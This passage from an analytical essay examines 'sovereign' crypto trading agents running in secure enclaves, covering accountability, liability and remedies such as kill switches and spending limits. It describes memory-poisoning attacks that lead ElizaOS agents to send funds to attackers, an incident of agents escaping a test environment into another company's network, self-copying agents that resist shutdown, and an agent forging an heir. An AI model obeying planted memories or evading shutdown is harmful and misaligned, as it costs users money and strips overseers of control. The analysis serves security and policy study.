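Hu and Rong have given conflicting accounts of how sovereign the Spore.fun agents were. Their 2025 study mentions a "kill switch" that let the developers terminate any agent at will. Their 2026 paper calls Spore.fun "near-maximally sovereign" and states that even the original developers cannot terminate its agents or reach their private keys. The earlier account deserves more weight because that study included interviews with the developers. The patches also support it, since the parent agent carries out the launch and someone must have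 been able to change its code. As with any upgrade, that person might also have been able to approve code that released the keys. Hu and Rong do not list checking the agents' attestation quotes among their methods, so their study cannot settle whether the agents had sole control.

### Steering an agent through its memory

The trolls who taught a Spore.fun agent an insult did little harm, but the same weakness can cost money. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ElizaOS, whose agents together managed more than $25 million at the time. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the language model, which can only request payments. The paper found that this did protect the keys, but an attacker who can persuade the model to request a payment doesn't need them.

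In their first test, researchers gave an agent an Ethereum wallet and an X account, and asked it for a small transfer in a public reply. The agent sent the money, first on a test network and then with real funds. The researchers could block this by marking text from X as untrusted data and instructing the model not to obey it.

False memories got around that defence. ElizaOS kept one history for all of an agent's users and platforms and fed parts of it back to the model as context. The researchers planted a false record through Discord. When a user later asked the agent on X to make a transfer, the agent sent the money to the researchers' address. The user's request was genuine and contained nothing for a filter to detect. The researchers also showed that someone who broke into the database could write false records directly. A TEE helps against this only if the database is inside it or the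 program can detect tampering.

Patlan and colleagues tested the problem more widely with a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks and 500 attacks. Malicious instructions in outside data almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four models they compared. But the most advanced reasoning model still acted on false memories 55.1 per cent of the time. The benchmark placed these memories directly in the model's context, so the figure does not measure how easily an attacker could plant them.

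Retraining worked much better than warnings. Training a small open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, on examples of these attacks cut their success rate from 85.1 to 1.7 per cent. But the test covered only simple, single-step tasks, and a real trading agent has to do more.

Shaw Walters, who created ElizaOS, responded that developers can reduce the risk by restricting who can give an agent which instructions. Patlan believes the attack can defeat such role-based defences, according to HEAL Security's *New attack can steal cryptocurrency by planting false memories in AI chatbots*, a summary of a report by Ars Technica. Access control makes sense for a personal assistant with one owner, but it suits a sovereign agent less well. A sovereign agent has no owner to authorise, and if it earns money on social media, it has to read what strangers write.

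Research since then suggests that the problem extends well beyond ElizaOS and the models of 2025. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against malicious instructions only partly cover attacks on memory. One common defence checks each memory before the agent stores it. According to *MemPoison* (2026), these checks are much less effective against attacks subtler than an openly false record, such as a record that stays dormant until a particular situation arises. *MemoryDojo* (2026) reports that a single poisoned observation can affect an agent's behaviour in later sessions, although how far the effect spreads varies greatly between memory systems.

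A TEE can't solve this, because the attacker doesn't tamper with the program. The false record arrives as an ordinary message, the agent's code processes it as designed, and the attestation quote stays valid. Allen and colleagues explain that a TEE can stop a dishonest host from editing an agent's memory and can confirm that a post came from X, but not that the post is honest. Announcing their survey, Juels said that naively combining the "hard" guarantees of crypto with AI models that nobody fully understands "can be like soldering Jell-O".

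The host can also interfere with the agent's memory without reading it, by stopping the machine and restarting it from an older saved state. This erases everything the agent has stored since. An agent that had recorded a customer as a fraud, for example, could go back to trusting that customer. Researchers have designed systems in which several TEEs keep track of the latest state, so that a restarted machine can check whether its own is out of date. A blockchain can also keep track of the latest state, but Allen and colleagues cite work showing that developers often connect TEEs and blockchains incorrectly.

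An operator who finds a false memory in an ordinary agent can pause the agent and delete the record. If the agent is truly sovereign, nobody can do either unless its developers included a way to repair its memory before they gave up control.

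## Whether sovereign agents reduce accountability

Critics object that nobody is accountable for what a sovereign agent does. Accountability can mean knowing which code acted, being able to stop or correct the agent, or having a person or company answer for any harm by explaining it, paying for it or facing punishment. Sole control affects each of these differently.

Attestation helps people know which code acted. Without it, operators can pass off their own actions as the agent's. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise tokens or approve salary payments.

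The benefit is smaller when the code is secret, as a trading agent's often is, because a quote then shows only that a program with a certain hash ran. Allen and colleagues describe a possible solution in which a language model in a TEE reads the secret code and publishes an assessment with the code's hash. Users could then check that the running agent is the one the model assessed. Whether a developer could write code that fools the model is an open question.

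Sole control makes an agent harder to stop or correct, and supporters intend this. It affects who answers for harm less directly. There is still a person who deployed the agent, but they can now say they had no way to prevent what it did.

### The critique

The critique is roughly that accountability requires a person who can answer for an agent and correct it, and that sole control removes that person. Because language models make mistakes and strangers can manipulate them, the critique holds that locking one into a TEE makes its mistakes harder to repair and leaves the victims with nobody to turn to.

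The claim about language models is well supported, including by the false-memory attacks on ElizaOS, and it follows that mistakes become harder to repair. The opening premise is weaker because it treats answering for an agent and correcting it as one ability. A company that sells a firework cannot stop it once a customer has lit it, but a court can still order the company to pay for the damage. Sole control prevents the operator from correcting the agent. Whether it also leaves victims without recourse depends on the law and on whether they can find the operator.

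### What the builders say

For *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed thirteen people with experience deploying such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees were five developers, three company founders, two researchers, a manager, the maker of a social app and the maker of a blockchain protocol. Five of the thirteen worked for companies that supply decentralised infrastructure, so they had a commercial interest in the idea. The study also drew on ten recorded talks and panels, whose speakers included Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and Shaw Walters of ElizaOS.

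The builders' main motive was trust, often because they saw people as the risk. One developer said that AIs would not trick people as humans do. Another said that investors trust an agent with its own keys because no human can dump its tokens on the market. A third called running the agent in a TEE "the only cure" for depositors' fear of a back door. The maker of the social app also liked the convenience of an agent that could carry out a policy without anyone waking at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction. The builders disagreed on what makes an agent decentralised, and the manager pointed out that the models run elsewhere.

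Several of them wanted more human control than the word "sovereign" suggests. A developer at a cloud provider said that a kill switch inside a TEE is very difficult to set up, and that it is hard to prove an agent has shut down for good. The developer favoured human "counselors" who could veto risky actions. The social app's agents had published posts that broke the community's norms, and nobody could delete them. The app's maker suggested letting a group freeze an agent or co-sign its upgrades. Three others said that people could disable most current agents by cutting off the outside services the agents need.

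When asked about responsibility, interviewees said that nobody can punish an agent, since it has no intent and no body to feel pain. Only one, a developer, clearly said who is responsible instead. The developer's team had not launched the token linked to their agent, but the developer said that "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does".

Hu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that accountability for these agents is "diffused" among developers, machine owners and token holders, and that possibly nobody is accountable. They give four reasons why existing law is inadequate: no single country's law fully applies, the technology makes outside control difficult, punishing the deployer may not stop the agent, and nobody can sue an agent because it is not a legal person. The point about punishment is sound, but the one about jurisdiction seems overstated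 for an agent on Phala's cloud, since the machine and its operator are each located in some country.

The interviews cannot settle the legal question. Hu and colleagues list no lawyers among their thirteen participants, found many of them through other participants, and did not interview people who had lost money to an agent. The interviews are better evidence of what builders had considered, and Hu and colleagues found that many had not foreseen these problems before deployment.

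### Agents that could outlast their operators

An agent that can pay its own way raises the stakes. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as one that can keep itself running without continuing human participation. Their definition does not require a TEE. They describe four levels:

- At Level 1, a person pays for the agent and can end it by cancelling its accounts.
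- At Level 2, the agent covers its own costs. The condition is E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is what it spends on model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It still depends on one host.
- At Level 3, it copies itself to new servers faster than anyone can shut the copies down.
- At Level 4, it also changes its own strategies and code as conditions change.

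An ElizaOS agent in a single CVM is at Level 2 at most, because shutting down the CVM stops the agent no matter how well the TEE protects its keys. Qu and colleagues consider even Spore.fun's agents limited, because those agents relied on selling one kind of token.

Several barriers remained when Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026. They cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading agents succeeded on only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects, but agents have improved so much since then that the figure is a poor guide to late 2026. Other problems may last longer. Small errors accumulate over a long job, and an agent that modifies itself can break things that used to work. Researchers also lacked benchmarks that measure an agent's revenue and costs together, so they could not easily tell which agents could support themselves. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models could rent servers and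 write self-copying programs but struggled with identity checks.

Qu and colleagues expect that if agents overcome these barriers, some will turn to spam, phishing or other crime because it pays better, even if their developers had harmless aims. Such agents could hire people for physical tasks, and could push down freelancers' wages. Once an agent had been copied and changed many times, its harmful acts would be hard to trace to a decision by its original developer. Hu (2026) adds in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that an agent may go on trading after its owner dies or loses the keys.

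A sovereign agent is not necessarily a rogue one. A rogue agent acts without the approval of the people responsible for it, whether or not they can override it. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment and got into the network of Hugging Face, another AI company. They were rogue but not sovereign, because they kept running on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could switch them off. A trading agent that holds its own keys and obeys the law would be sovereign without being rogue. Sovereignty becomes dangerous when an agent goes rogue, because it can prevent people from switching the agent off, which is the usual remedy.

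### Who is liable when nobody holds the keys

People harmed by an agent cannot sue it, and its owner may have a defence. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an owner could argue they neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision. Attestation could strengthen that argument, since an operator who has given up control can use it as evidence.

The natural reply is that the operator chose to deploy the agent and to give up the means of correcting it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) suggests that the law could hold the "Parent" of an "Orphan AI" strictly liable. Under strict liability, a person pays for harm even if they were not careless, so a lack of control would be no defence. Courts already look to developers in some cases. Qu and colleagues cite a Florida judge who in 2025 let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's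 suicide. The ruling did not decide whether the developers were liable, and the case did not involve an agent that nobody could control.

Financial regulation may work differently. Prosecutors in the United States and the Netherlands have pursued developers of Tornado Cash, a service that mixes crypto payments to hide their origin. Allen and colleagues explain that the argument depends on whether maintaining the service amounts to running a regulated business, not on who first wrote the unchangeable smart contracts. A similar approach to agents could favour an operator who stops maintaining an agent over one who keeps fixing its bugs. Holding people liable for deploying an agent would avoid that incentive, but it would do little about operators who hide their identity. Qu and colleagues expect some people to release agents anonymously as experiments.

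Hosts can still stop the machines that run today's ElizaOS agents, but they cannot delete a false memory or return stolen money, and switching off a machine can leave users unable to withdraw the money that remains. Hosts also cannot see what an agent is doing when they decide whether to stop it.

Supporters have a stronger argument when they say that operators abuse the control critics want them to keep, as the impersonation cases show. But these cases are a reason not to let operators spend the money or post in the agent's name, and a much weaker reason not to let someone pause the agent.

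### A hypothetical theft

Suppose a developer launches an ElizaOS trading agent on Phala Cloud, and forty people together deposit $200,000 in USDC, a token issued by Circle and worth one dollar. The developer has permanently given up the power to approve new code, and the agent's attestation quote is valid. A stranger then plants a false memory in the agent that gives a new address for withdrawals. When a user next asks for a withdrawal, the agent sends all the money to the stranger.

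The developer could have prevented the attack before launch by keeping each user's memories separate, or by allowing withdrawals only to the addresses that had made deposits. Users could have read the code and noticed that these protections were missing, though few would have. Phala could not have seen the attack, because the TEE hid the agent's memory from it. Once the developer had given up control, nobody could have fixed the weakness, even if a researcher had warned everyone a month before the attack.

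Nobody can reverse the payment on the blockchain. Circle can freeze USDC, and Allen and colleagues note that it does so in response to sanctions requests. But the thief might exchange the tokens for an asset no company can freeze. Phala could stop the machine, which would protect anyone about to make a deposit but would not recover the money.

The thief should be liable for the loss. If the thief can't be found, the users could turn to the developer, who would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable because researchers demonstrated it on ElizaOS in 2025. A court would probably also consider what the developer had promised and whether they charged a fee. Claims against Phala or ElizaOS's contributors look weaker, because they supplied general tools that worked as described. If the developer is anonymous, the forty users may have nobody to sue.

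The valid quote would be evidence that the developer had not changed the code, but a quote cannot show who sent a message on Discord. The stranger could be the developer, who knew the agent's weaknesses better than anyone. A dishonest developer could therefore leave a weakness in the agent, prove that no human controls it, and then rob it from outside.

An ordinary agent could have lost the money in the same way, and the payment would have been just as final. Its operator could have fixed the weakness after the warning, but could also have stolen the money without having to trick the agent.

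### What each remedy gives back

Spending limits give no human any new power, so supporters of sovereign agents can accept them. A limit of $4,000 a day would have stretched the theft over fifty days. Such a limit works best in a smart contract that holds the money, because a limit in the agent's own code does nothing once someone has copied the key. But if nobody can intervene, the thief can take the full limit every day. Allen and colleagues also describe circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent that spends abnormally fast. Someone then has to decide whether it may resume.

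Hu and colleagues argue that a kill switch, which lets people halt an agent, defeats the purpose of a trustless agent because it keeps a human in control. Whether it does depends on what else the switch allows. A contract could let any three of five named people pause payments for a few days without letting them spend the money or see the key. They could still cause harm, for instance by freezing the funds while prices fell.

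Upgrades by vote go further by restoring the ability to correct an agent, including its memory. A developer in the interview study said their key management system could let a DAO, an organisation whose members vote through a blockchain, decide on updates under its voting rules. A majority could still approve code that pays that majority. A week's delay before each upgrade would give users time to withdraw, but it would leave known weaknesses open in the meantime.

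Timed recovery returns full control to the operator after a set period, which was seven days for TEE_HEE. It suits a social media account that someone would otherwise lose for good. With the trading agent, users would still have to trust the developer with their money once that period ended.

Signed records help people find out what happened. VET ("Verifiable Execution Traces"), proposed by Grigor and colleagues, assumes that the host may be dishonest. Each agent has an identity document that lists its language model and tools and how to verify the output of each. If an outside company runs the model, VET can use a "web proof", in which the host and an independent notary jointly operate the encrypted connection to the company, so that neither can complete it alone. The notary cannot read the conversation but signs a commitment to it, a value that fixes the contents without revealing them.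 The host can later disclose parts of the conversation, and anyone can check that they are genuine.

VET would fill a gap in ElizaOS's sample deployment, where the quote does not cover the model's replies. A web proof shows that a reply came from the named company, though not that the company ran the model it advertised. Grigor and colleagues tested the idea with a trading agent called VeriTrade, which gets its decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5 and publishes a proof with each one. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when a TEE relayed the request instead. Delays grew in longer conversations, and by the 32nd message a reply with a proof took roughly two to seven times as long as one without. These delays are acceptable for an agent that trades a few times a day.

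A host can still delay or withhold VET's records, or present an old one as new. In the hypothetical theft, investigators could use a full record to find the false memory and perhaps the account used to plant it. But every proof would be valid, because the model did give the recorded replies.

None of these remedies ensures that someone pays the victims. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil and Al Kafi, 2026) proposes cryptographically linking every agent's actions to a responsible person. Hu explores how this approach could fail through a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. In the scenario's final stage, an agent buys false identity credentials, invents an heir and in effect inherits itself.

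Another approach is to make the agent a limited legal person, which victims could sue and which would have to carry insurance. Qu and colleagues warn that developers could use this to avoid liability, and propose letting authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds while keeping those who enable or profit from the agent liable. Seizure would be difficult if only a program in a TEE could sign transfers of the money, so it would probably depend on a company such as Circle, or on collateral kept outside the agent's control.

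*The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends making the human sponsor liable at first, then moving gradually towards insurance and collateral. It argues that sponsor liability threatens autonomy because sponsors would control their agents tightly to limit their own risk. Insurance might have a similar effect, since an insurer could refuse to cover an agent that had no spending limit and that nobody could pause.
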